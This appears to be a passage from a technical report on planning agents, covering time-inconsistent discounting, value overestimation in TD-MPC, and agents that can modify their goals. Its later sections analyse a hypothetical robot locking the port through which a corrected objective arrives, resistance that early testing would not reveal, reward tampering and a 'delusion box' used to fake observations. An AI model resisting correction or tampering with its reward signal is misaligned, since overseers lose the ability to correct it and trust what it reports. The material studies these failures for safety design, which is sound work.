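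Every plan the agent made included the large reward, yet it collected only 792. Other agents collected the same amount, but they consistently planned to take small rewards, so consistency does not guarantee that an agent serves the designer's objective. An agent with power discounting was also consistent, although it took small rewards for about the first hundred steps before it became far-sighted enough to go for the large one, and it collected 15,412.

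The experiment is a good illustration, but its parameter values are unreliable. Of the eleven values of κ tested, only 1.8 produced inconsistent actions. Lamont and colleagues report short-sighted behaviour below that value and far-sighted behaviour above it, but in their printed formula a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted. The formula also gives a different best plan at 1.8. Going for the large reward at once scores 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while taking the small reward first scores about 89. The formula makes procrastination the best plan when κ is above about 8. At κ = 10, taking the small reward first scores 20.4, while going for the large reward at once scores 19.6.

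### A forecast rise that never comes

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can also postpone a plan forever if its world model is wrong. The following example is an illustration written for this report, not a published result.

An agent can collect a payment once, at any step. The payment is always 1, but at every step the world model predicts that the payment will rise by 10% on the next step and then stay the same. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step. Collecting now is worth 1, and waiting one step appears to be worth 1.1γ, so the agent waits if γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

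With γ = 0.95, if the agent carries out its first plan without revising it, it waits one step and collects 1 instead of the 1.1 it expected. The delay reduces its discounted return by 5%. If the agent replans, it sees at step 2 that the payment is still 1. But the model again forecasts a 10% rise, so the agent waits again, and it will do the same at every later step.

| How the agent acts (γ = 0.95) | Step at which it collects | Value seen from step 1 |
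|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 1 | 1 |
| Carries out its first plan | 2 | 0.95 |
| Replans and fully corrects the forecast after one error | 2 | 0.95 |
| Replans and corrects the forecast by a tenth of each error | 8 | 0.70 |
| Replans without correction, with a deadline at step 20 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Replans without correction or deadline | Never | 0 |

Replanning kept the parking robot's error on the slope constant instead of letting it grow, but here it turns a small loss into a total one. New observations correct the agent's estimate of the current payment but not its forecast of the next one. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, because the model forecasts only one rise and the best plan under the model is always to wait for it.

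Like the two-step agent, this agent continues at every step while planning to stop at the next, so the agents' actions and plans don't show why they keep postponing. Comparing their forecasts with outcomes does. The two-step agent always predicted the payments correctly, so it would stop only if it changed how it weighs the future or how it predicts its own choices. The other agent has been wrong about the payment at every step, and it could have learned from the first mistake.

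### Naive and sophisticated planners

An agent with inconsistent preferences can still plan well if it knows they are inconsistent. Economists call a planner naive if it assumes it will weigh its options later as it does now, and sophisticated if it correctly predicts how its preferences will shift.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, express the difference in one formula. The value of taking action a in state s, when that choice is d steps in the future, is

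$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here U is the immediate reward, k is the strength of the discounting, s′ is the next state and a′ is the predicted next action. Both planners use this formula, and both set the delay d to 0 when they actually choose an action. The naive planner predicts a′ as the choice it would make at delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner predicts a′ with the delay reset to 0, so its prediction matches what it will do.

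In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes the shop. Suppose the café is worth 10 and the doughnut 4, with k = 1. The shop is three steps away, and the café is five steps away by the short route and seven by a longer route that avoids the shop. At the start, the café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 by the short route and the doughnut is worth 4/4 = 1. Alice, who is naive, takes the short route to the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

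Beth is sophisticated and predicts that the short route would end with a doughnut, which is worth 1 to her now. Reaching the café by the long route is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so she takes the long route.

If there were no detour, Beth's foresight could make her give up sooner. She might go straight to another, slightly closer doughnut shop, since she expects to end up with a doughnut anyway. Evans and colleagues also note that a sophisticated agent will still choose inconsistently if it can't avoid the tempting state. If the café is valuable enough, though, Beth will correctly predict that she can walk past the shop.

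An observer can't always tell why an agent took a detour. If a noodle shop in the same area is closed, Beth may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues built a program that weighs such explanations together, because a program that treats every lapse as random error can wrongly infer that an agent values what it does.

### Playing against later selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players in a game. Each player chooses the action for one step and judges the whole outcome by the agent's weights at that step.

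In one of their examples, the first player gives the first three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2. It can end the game with a reward of 4, which it values at 8. Or it can continue and let the second player choose between two reward sequences, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 3). The first player values these at 5 and 9, so a naive agent would continue in the hope of getting 9. But the second player gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1, so it values the rest of the first sequence at 9 and the rest of the second at 6. It will choose the first sequence, which is worth only 5 to the first player, so the first player does better by ending the game.

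Reasoning backwards from the last choice in this way leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy in which no player would gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists even when the game never ends, provided that rewards in the distant future count for little enough. They also show that no single set of discount weights can always reproduce the resulting behaviour.

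The two-step agent has exactly two of these policies. It would stop at any odd step under one and at any even step under the other. Neither policy gives the agent a reason to deviate. If it expects to stop at the next step, waiting yields slightly more reward. If it expects to continue at the next step, any later reward falls outside its window, so it should stop now. The first policy yields 1/2 at step 1 and the second yields 2/3 at step 2, both much better than nothing.

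The agent must still choose one of the two policies. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose the second policy because it yields more reward, but they say researchers have given surprisingly little attention to how players should choose in general. They see this difficulty as another reason to give agents consistent weights from the start. It is also not always clear that an agent should follow an equilibrium at all.

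The method also requires the agent to know exactly how it will weigh rewards at every later step, including after any goal change it foresees. Designers who can specify those weights that precisely could usually give the agent consistent weights instead.

### Commitment

An agent can also prevent its later self from changing the plan. Strotz opens his paper with Odysseus, who asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's everyday examples include low-return savings clubs and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

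The simplest way for a planning agent to commit is to carry out more than the first action of each plan. If the two-step agent had to carry out both actions, it would continue at step 1, stop at step 2 and earn 2/3. With the same commitment, the agent waiting for the false rise would lose only one step. But the parking robot rolled farther and farther from its mark when it carried out its whole first plan without revising it.

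Strotz thought people commit themselves less often than his theory suggests because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. Commitment is therefore most useful to an agent that predicts its environment well but its own later choices badly.

Another objection is that the earlier self may have the worse judgement. People can bind themselves by borrowing for an immediate pleasure as well as by saving for a house. Strotz's answer was that he would trust people to bind themselves on how to divide their resources between future dates, as long as none of those dates was close. His reason was that a hyperbolic discounter puts far too much weight on the next few days but weighs two distant years almost equally.

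He found no general answer to whose preferences should count, because he saw a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". Designers of an artificial agent can at least compare its successive plans with their own objective. If they want the stopping agent to collect a payment within ten steps, they can give it a fixed lifetime of ten steps without having to decide which of its successive preferences should count.

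### What an agent could do and what it would do

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether people should base their choices on what they could do later or on what they will actually do. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a well-known variation in 1986.

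The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks a professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. She is able to review the paper, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

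Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than agreeing.

The ordinary planning formula scores a first action by the best series of actions that could follow it, which resembles possibilism. A sophisticated planner scores the action by what the planner will actually do next, as in actualism. Naive planning only partly matches possibilism, because a naive planner falsely believes that it will write the review. A possibilist can know that the professor won't write it and still hold that she ought to agree, since her unwillingness doesn't release her from the obligation.

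Critics object that possibilism can require people to take the first step towards the worst outcome. In a more extreme version of the case, the student will commit suicide without a job offer, and possibilism still requires the professor to agree. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she isn't going to write the review. They can even accept that a friend should advise her to decline, since that is the best the friend can do for the student.

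Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people escape obligations by being unreliable. It can also imply that someone should commit a serious wrong. Suppose a murderer will choose to kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but will kill nobody else if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he should kill one person today, even though he could refrain from killing on both days.

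Jackson and Pargetter accept that what the professor ought to do depends on which options we compare. She ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the review if the options are whole courses of action. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Their critics object that a person who has to answer the student now still doesn't know which verdict to follow.

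On another group of views, called securitism, what an agent ought to do depends on what it can make sure of now. If the professor would write the review after firmly deciding today to agree and write it, she ought to make that decision. If no decision today would get the review written, she should treat her later failure as a fixed fact, much as she would treat someone else's. For a planning agent, a plan counts as an option only if adopting it now would lead the agent to carry it out. Stopping at step 2 therefore isn't an option for the two-step agent at step 1, because it will make a new plan at step 2 whatever it decided earlier.

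Timmerman and Cohen (2016), in *Moral Obligations*, try to keep the advantages of both possibilism and actualism by distinguishing two kinds of moral "ought". In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, Timmerman (2019) prefers a version that is possibilist about which actions are right but actualist about how people should make decisions. Designers could similarly measure an agent's performance against the best it could have achieved, while having it choose each action based on a realistic forecast of what it will do next.

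Most of this debate assumes that there is already a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people whose later choices are still open. Many artificial agents also choose partly at random, so their designers can at best estimate how likely each later action is. If the three outcomes for the student are worth 10, 6 and 0, and the aim is to maximize expected value, the professor should agree only if she is more than 60% likely to write the review.

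## Wrong forecasts of the agent's own later actions and goals

Many learned planners have an unrealistic forecast of their own later actions built in, because they learn the terminal value for one policy but use another policy to choose actions.

### Two policies in one agent

TD-MPC computes its terminal value as if its fast policy, the actor, will take over at the horizon, but the planner keeps choosing every action. In the later version, TD-MPC2, the planner scores 512 three-step action sequences at a time, 24 of them proposed by the actor.

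In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested trained TD-MPC2 agents with the planner and with the actor alone. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum with a single control, the agents scored 595 with the planner and 551 without it. On a task of making a simulated humanoid with 24 controls walk, they scored 899 with the planner and 142 without it.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates of the actor's value were far too high. Accurate estimates would be too low for an agent that plans, because the actor is a weaker policy than the planner.

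### How the overestimate builds up

The error comes from the way the value function, or critic, learns.

1. The planner acts, so the stored experience contains the planner's actions and their results.
2. For each stored step, training moves the critic's estimate towards r + γQ̂(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. Here a′ is the action the actor would take in s′, whatever the planner did there.
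3. If the planner rarely takes actions like a′, the critic has little evidence about them and has to extrapolate.
4. Training also pushes the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to settle on actions that the critic overrates.
5. The overestimate enters the target for the previous step, then the target for the step before that.
6. An agent that followed its actor would try the overrated action, receive less than predicted and correct the estimate. The planner often chooses something else, so the agent never collects the experience that would correct it.

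Small errors can grow large this way. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. In each next state, the actor finds an untried action that the critic rates e points above the true value of carrying on, as the critic currently estimates it. The critic's estimate V then settles where

$$V = 1 + \gamma (V + e), \quad\text{so}\quad V = 100 + 99e$$

An error of one point per step almost doubles the estimate.

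Lin and colleagues illustrate the last step of the list with a world of six states, two of them end points. The critic overrates one end point. An agent that looks one step ahead and starts on the left always reaches the better end point, so it never learns that the other is overrated. When it later starts on the right, the error misleads it. A greedy agent would have gone to the overrated end point and corrected the estimate.

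In this small world, the planner only delays the correction. An actor controlling a robot with dozens of joints has far more untried actions to choose from. Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the actor's average discounted return over 100 episodes. The error was 15% for a simulated hopper with 4 controls and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746% when walking over slopes and 2,159% when running.

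The largest figure is so high partly because the actor scores so low. On the same running task, the agents Spieler and Behnke tested scored 136 with the planner and 8 without it. An estimate twenty times too high for the actor may therefore be much closer to the planner's score.

The direction of the error can also change. When Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 on a task with a running dog, it overestimated values early on and underestimated them by the end. They conclude that the mechanism may be more complex than a systematic overestimate.

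### How much the planner depends on the estimate

A longer planning horizon makes the planner less dependent on its terminal value. If the world model is exact and the search finds the best plan, a bound that Lin and colleagues take from earlier work limits the loss compared with the best policy to

$$\frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\,\xi$$

where ξ is the largest difference between the terminal value and the best achievable value. With γ = 0.99, this is 198ξ for a one-step plan, 65ξ for a three-step plan and 5.7ξ for a thirty-step plan. This helps explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite its inflated estimates. With a learned model, however, a longer plan also accumulates more prediction error.

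Lin and colleagues also argue that the mismatch reinforces itself. Critic errors widen the performance gap between planner and actor. A wide gap means that their actions differ, so the critic gets even less data on what the actor would do. Their bound on the gap after each round of training includes the previous gap multiplied by (1 + γ^H)/(1 − γ^H), which is about 66 for γ = 0.99 and H = 3. This upper bound, which they call quite loose, allows the gap to grow but doesn't show that it does. Their measurements on the running task are better evidence. With a one-step horizon, the error grew almost linearly over two million training steps, while with a three-step horizon it grew faster at first and then slowed.

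### Making the forecast come true

Designers can reduce the mismatch by making the actor behave more like the planner. Lin and colleagues did this by changing the actor's training so that it maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + \beta \log \mu(a|s)$$

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second keeps the actor's choices varied. The new third term favours actions that the planner was likely to take, according to the stored record μ. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimate on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on the humanoid tasks.

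*Beyond Policy Alignment* reports that the repair raised TD-MPC2's return from 196 to 852 on running and from 210 to 902 on slopes, but left it at about 100 on a difficult balancing task. The comparison somewhat favours the repair, because the repaired agents trained for three million steps and the TD-MPC2 agents for two million.

In a further test on two tasks, Lin and colleagues trained the actor only to copy the planner, not to maximise the critic's estimate. This actor did nearly as well, so most of the benefit on these tasks seems to come from keeping the actor to actions the agent has tried.

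BMPC, another variant of TD-MPC2, also trains its actor to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke instead addressed the mismatch with Dream-MPC, a planner that stays close to the actor. It takes five action sequences from the actor and improves each with one small adjustment along the model's gradient. It also penalizes sequences when several learned value functions disagree. Each decision requires 15 predictions from the world model, compared with 9,216 for the usual planner.

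| Trained agent and benchmark | Own planner | Actor alone | Dream-MPC planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 657 | 367 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 | 379 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 67% | 38% | 62% |
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 711 | 706 | 725 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 769 | 428 | 874 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 58% | 83% | 79% |

Each row averages eight tasks, with three training runs per task. In the BMPC agents, the actor matches the planner on DeepMind Control and beats it on Meta-World, and Dream-MPC improves on the BMPC planner on all three benchmarks. In the TD-MPC2 agents, Dream-MPC improves on the actor but not on the original planner, since a planner that stays close to a weak actor keeps much of the actor's weakness.

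The penalty for disagreement can also lower performance. When Spieler and Behnke added it to TD-MPC2's own planner, the average HumanoidBench score fell from 761 to 166. Almost all of the drop came from one reaching task, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

Accurately forecasting its own later actions isn't enough for an agent to perform well, either. On the running-dog task, Spieler and Behnke also trained TD-MPC2 without a planner, so the actor chose every action. The value errors were small, but the agent performed worse, apparently because it had never encountered the actions that earn high rewards.

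*Beyond Policy Alignment* starts from the repair by Lin and colleagues and makes three more changes.

- The critic's targets include up to three rewards that the planner really earned before they rely on an estimate. In the example above, three observed rewards per target would reduce the overestimate from 99e to about 33e.
- The planner lowers a terminal value when the value functions disagree about it.
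- The actor gives more weight to copying the planner's actions from episodes with high returns.

The average return rose from 98 to 387 on the difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 255 and 200. Across thirteen humanoid tasks, the average rose on eight and fell on five, including running, where it fell from 852 to 658.

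Removing any of the three changes lowered the average on the balancing task. On hurdles, removing the new targets raised the average from 466 to 530 and the success rate from 19% to 47%. The paper doesn't measure how accurate the critic became, so the gains don't show that the agent's forecast of its own behaviour improved. With a real robot arm placing a wrench on a nut, the new method succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and the earlier repair in 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

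### When a false self-forecast is harmless

An agent using rollout mispredicts its own later actions, but these errors do no harm. Bertsekas discusses the method in terms of costs, though the argument also works with rewards.

Suppose the agent has an exact world model and knows the exact value V^μ of a base policy μ. At every step, it takes the action with the highest r(s,a) + γV^μ(s′), as if it were going to follow μ from then on. Then

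$$V^\mu(s_0) \le r_0 + \gamma V^\mu(s_1) \le r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^\mu(s_2) \le \dots$$

The first inequality holds because the base policy's own action is one of the options, and choosing it would give exactly V^μ(s₀). The second holds for the same reason at the next state. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the sums approach the agent's actual return, so the agent does at least as well as the base policy. In a world with chance events, the same argument applies to averages.

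Suppose a warehouse robot's base policy follows a sixteen-move route and ignores two side doors. With −1 per move, +20 for the delivery and γ = 1, the route is worth 4. Going through the first door saves four moves, and going through the second saves three. At the first door, the robot expects to go through it and then ignore the second, for a total return of 8. When it reaches the second door, it goes through it too, for a total return of 11, so its self-forecast was wrong only because it underestimated how well it would choose later.

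The proof doesn't need V^μ to be the value of a policy that the agent will follow. It needs a terminal value V̂ that meets the following condition at every state the agent reaches:

$$V̂(s) \le \max_a \big[r(s,a) + \gamma V̂(s')\big]$$

In other words, there must be an action whose reward, plus the discounted terminal value of the next state, is at least the terminal value of the current state. With γ = 1 and the signs reversed, this is the condition that control engineers place on a terminal cost.

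Learned systems often fail this condition because the critic only estimates the actor's value and may predict a reward that no action can obtain. If the critic rates an unexplored storeroom at 15 when the route through it is worth 2, the robot will give up a route worth 11 to go there. The world model is also inexact, so the predicted rewards and next states can be wrong. But a uniform overestimate breaks the condition without changing the ranking of plans of equal length.

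### Agents that can change their own goals

Rollout also assumes that the agent will keep maximising the same thing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function or policy for the next step. A utility function scores what has happened so far, much as a reward does. The agent can make any such change at any time and knows what the change will do.

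The value of an action then depends on how the agent forecasts and judges its own future. For an agent that Everitt and colleagues call realistic, it is

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, u_t is the agent's present utility function, and π′ is the policy the agent will have after the action. An "ignorant" agent uses its present policy in place of π′, which makes it resemble a naive planner. A "hedonistic" agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs.

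| Agent | Judges the future by | Response to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later utility functions | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy an easy score |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Is indifferent to it | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that can use a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will do this, because no other plan can score higher. A realistic agent won't, because its present utility function rewards winning, and a later version that gets a utility of 1 for any move will win fewer games.

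An ignorant agent gives the same score to two actions that differ only in how they change the agent. For example, a Mars rover can modify itself by driving into a rock and damaging its computer. If two routes look equally good and one leads into the rock, an ignorant rover may take either, because it predicts that it will act equally well after either one.

They prove that a realistic agent will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, whatever policies it adopts. Suppose an action would install a policy that chooses badly after some observation. Every observation has a positive probability, so the agent would expect more value from doing the same thing in the world while keeping its present policy, and it will never install the worse one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that an agent will not change its utility function or its discounting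 if it judges changes by its present ones and modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem is reassuring only if the original utility function is right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers later want to correct a mistake in that function. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want will also have a reason to stop learning. Their theorems cover only the changes an agent makes to itself, but the same value functions can describe an agent whose designers are about to change its objective.

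### A robot with a scheduled update

Suppose engineers have told a robot to deliver red crates, and it can deliver four an hour. They now realise they need blue crates and will replace the robot's objective at the end of the hour. The robot plans two hours ahead. This hour it can deliver four red crates, or deliver three and use the remaining time to lock the port through which the update will arrive.

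A robot that foresees the change expects to deliver four red crates if it leaves the port open, because it will deliver only blue ones in the second hour. If it locks the port, it expects to deliver seven red crates, three in the first hour and four in the second, so it locks the port. A robot that plans as if its present objective will last expects eight red crates with the port open and seven with it locked, so it leaves the port open. Its forecast of eight is false, and it does worse by its present objective than the other robot. But it delivers four blue crates to the engineers in the second hour, and the other robot delivers none.

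The robot doesn't have to be certain about the update to resist it. If it thinks the update has probability p, leaving the port open is worth 8 − 4p, so locking it, which is worth 7, is better when p is above one quarter. A robot that wrongly expects an update also does worse, because it wastes time locking the port.

Now suppose the engineers switch the objective between red and blue every hour to match the lorries that arrive, and the robot cannot reach the port. The robot can deliver four crates an hour, or it can spend one hour arranging crates of one colour by the exit and deliver nine of them in the next.

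| Choice in the first hour | Value if the robot foresees the change | Value if it assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
| One update: deliver | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| One update: deliver and lock the port | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Hourly switches: deliver | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Hourly switches: arrange crates | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The robot that assumes its objective won't change spends the first hour arranging red crates. Its objective then switches to blue, so it clears the red crates away and arranges blue ones. It starts over like this every hour and never delivers anything, although its predictions about crates and exits are always correct. The robot that foresees the switches delivers four crates every hour.

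A record of past switches would let the first robot correct its forecast and stop wasting work, but it would also give the robot a reason to lock the port if it got the chance. Designers who want an agent to prepare for changes in its objective therefore need to do more than improve its self-forecasts. Withholding the information doesn't solve the problem either, since the agent may work out that a change is coming.

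Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still maximise the ignorant value function. Such a robot would know about the update but score its plans as if the update weren't coming. This would remove its reason to lock the port without the engineers having to keep the update secret, but the robot would still waste its work when the objective switched every hour.

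It would also have no reason to keep the port open, and it would stack crates in front of the port if that saved a move. It would not protect the port from an intruder who wanted to install a harmful objective. The realistic robot would resist the intruder, which in this case would serve the designers.

For the hourly switches, the engineers could instead give the robot one lasting goal, "deliver the colour on the current order". A switch would then change the state of the world but not the goal. The robot could arrange blue crates during a red hour and deliver nine in the next, for an average of 4.5 an hour, and it would have no reason to block the switches. But if blue crates were easier to deliver, it might gain by changing the order to blue.

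In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between tampering with the function that calculates an agent's reward and tampering with the inputs to that function. They use causal diagrams to work out when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. They describe design principles against each kind of tampering and conclude that, used together, these can prevent both from becoming instrumental goals. The theorem about realistic agents covers only changes to the utility function, so it doesn't rule out a chess agent that makes the game program report false wins.

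The planning horizon also affects when a robot resists. If the update is due at the end of the fifth hour, a robot that plans two hours ahead has no reason to lock the port until the fifth hour begins, unless its terminal value accounts for the update. Engineers who tested the robot during the first four hours would see no resistance.

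## Objectives measured on predicted states

Engineers can accidentally change a warehouse robot's objective by retraining its world model, even if they leave the scoring function alone. The planner scores each candidate plan on the internal state the world model predicts it will lead to, not on the actual outcome. If retraining makes a high-scoring state represent a different situation in the warehouse, the robot will pursue that situation instead.

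Let e be the encoder, the part of the model that turns an observation o into an internal state z, and let c be the scoring function. In the real warehouse, the robot then pursues situations with a high score c(e(o)), which depends on both the encoder and the scoring function.

Training for accurate prediction doesn't fix e. Take any reversible relabelling h of the internal states, and let a new model use

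$$z' = h(z), \qquad f'(z',a) = h\big(f(h^{-1}(z'),a)\big)$$

If the part of the model that turns states back into observations undoes the relabelling, the new model predicts exactly the same observations as the old one, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. But c(h(z)) may still rank situations differently from c(z).

Suppose the model's internal state is two numbers. The engineers find that the first tracks the crates at the packing station and the second tracks the battery charge, so they set the score equal to the first. They later retrain the model from a new random starting point, and the two numbers come out in the opposite order. The predictions are as good as before, but the robot now maximises its charge and stays at the dock.

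Planners that compare a predicted state with an encoded goal image, like those Tian and colleagues tested, avoid this fault because the retrained model encodes the image again. But retraining can still change which states count as close to the goal. Suppose the goal image shows the crate in the right place and a lamp on. One plan puts the crate there but leaves the lamp off, while another ends with the lamp on but the crate a metre away. If the encoder assigns a distance of 0.5 to the lamp and 1 to the metre, the planner picks the first plan. It switches to the second if retraining raises the lamp's distance to 2.

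### When one internal state becomes two

A more accurate model can also make a goal ambiguous. Suppose the robot's unloading arm has always put crates on the packing bench, and the world model represents this as a single state, "crate at the station", which scores 20. The engineers install a better arm that can also set crates on the floor. After retraining, the model has two states, "crate on the bench" and "crate on the floor by the bench". A bench delivery takes eight moves and a floor delivery takes six, and each move scores −1.

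| How the old score carries over | Bench delivery | Floor delivery | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states score 20 | 12 | 14 | Floor |
| Only the bench scores 20 | 12 | −6 | Bench |
| Only the floor scores 20 | −8 | 14 | Floor |
| Each state scores 10 | 2 | 4 | Floor |
| Neither state matches the old one | −8 | −6 | Stay put (0) |

The designers want crates on the bench, but they never had to choose between these readings when they wrote the goal.

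Past deliveries don't settle whether a crate must be on the bench to count as delivered, even though every earlier crate ended up there. Suppose every earlier crate was also brown, and the retrained model separates brown crates from white ones. Counting only crates that match the earlier ones would then make white crates worthless, although the designers want both colours delivered. The records show the same pattern for position and colour, so the robot needs to know why the designers wanted the crates at the station.

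### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to describe its environment. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model with one in which its goal is no longer well defined. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the agent can't evaluate how good a state is.

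His proposal is to translate states instead of goals. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map from the old model to the new one. Translating a state from the new model to the old one, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give the same result as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction and for the agent's predicted sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

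De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the results for the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the old third cell.

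| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the new fourth cell, which is one step from the right-hand end, as the old third cell was. But the old third cell was also two steps from the left-hand end, so if the designers chose it because a power socket was there, they would want the new third cell.

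The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so it can't reflect the designers' reasons. In the warehouse, if "on the bench" and "on the floor" both resemble the old state more than any other, the map sends both to that state. Both then score 20, and the robot leaves crates on the floor.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He offered it to get other people working on the problem.

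### Goals defined on observations

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal on what the agent observes, because a change of model doesn't change the possible observations. Reinforcement learning does this when the agent receives its reward as a signal. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

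*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses what a capable agent would do with such a goal. It adds a "delusion box" to the environment, a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. In the warehouse, the robot might do this by holding a photograph of a delivered crate in front of the station's scanner.

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of r̄ per step by honest work, where 1 is the maximum, and believes with probability P that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since the agent might earn the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

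$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With r̄ = 0.6, this is about 71%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that tries to make its observations satisfy a goal, and about one that tries to predict its observations correctly. The second agent can program the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception. It learns little from observations it has written itself, so it won't use the box consistently. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. The results also assume agents with unlimited computing power.

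A better world model wouldn't help here. The robot with the photograph correctly predicts what the scanner will report.

### Utility computed from the learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* was a reply to this result. Its author, Bill Hibbard, proposed that the agent first learn a model q of its environment and then compute utility from the model's internal states. Since the agent can't be sure which internal history z lies behind its observations and actions h, it averages over them:

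$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

In one of his two examples, the agent can see an on/off switch that holds its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent does not use its delusion box to control what it sees, because it would then lose track of the switch and average 0.5.

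Hibbard says that his examples don't prove the point for any broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a general version. ("Wireheading" is the usual name for an agent's interference with its own reward signal.) They divide the state into an inner part š, such as the positions on a chess board, and a part d that describes any tampering with the reward signal. If utility depends only on š, an action is worth

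$$V(a) = \sum_{š} B(š \mid a)\, u(š)$$

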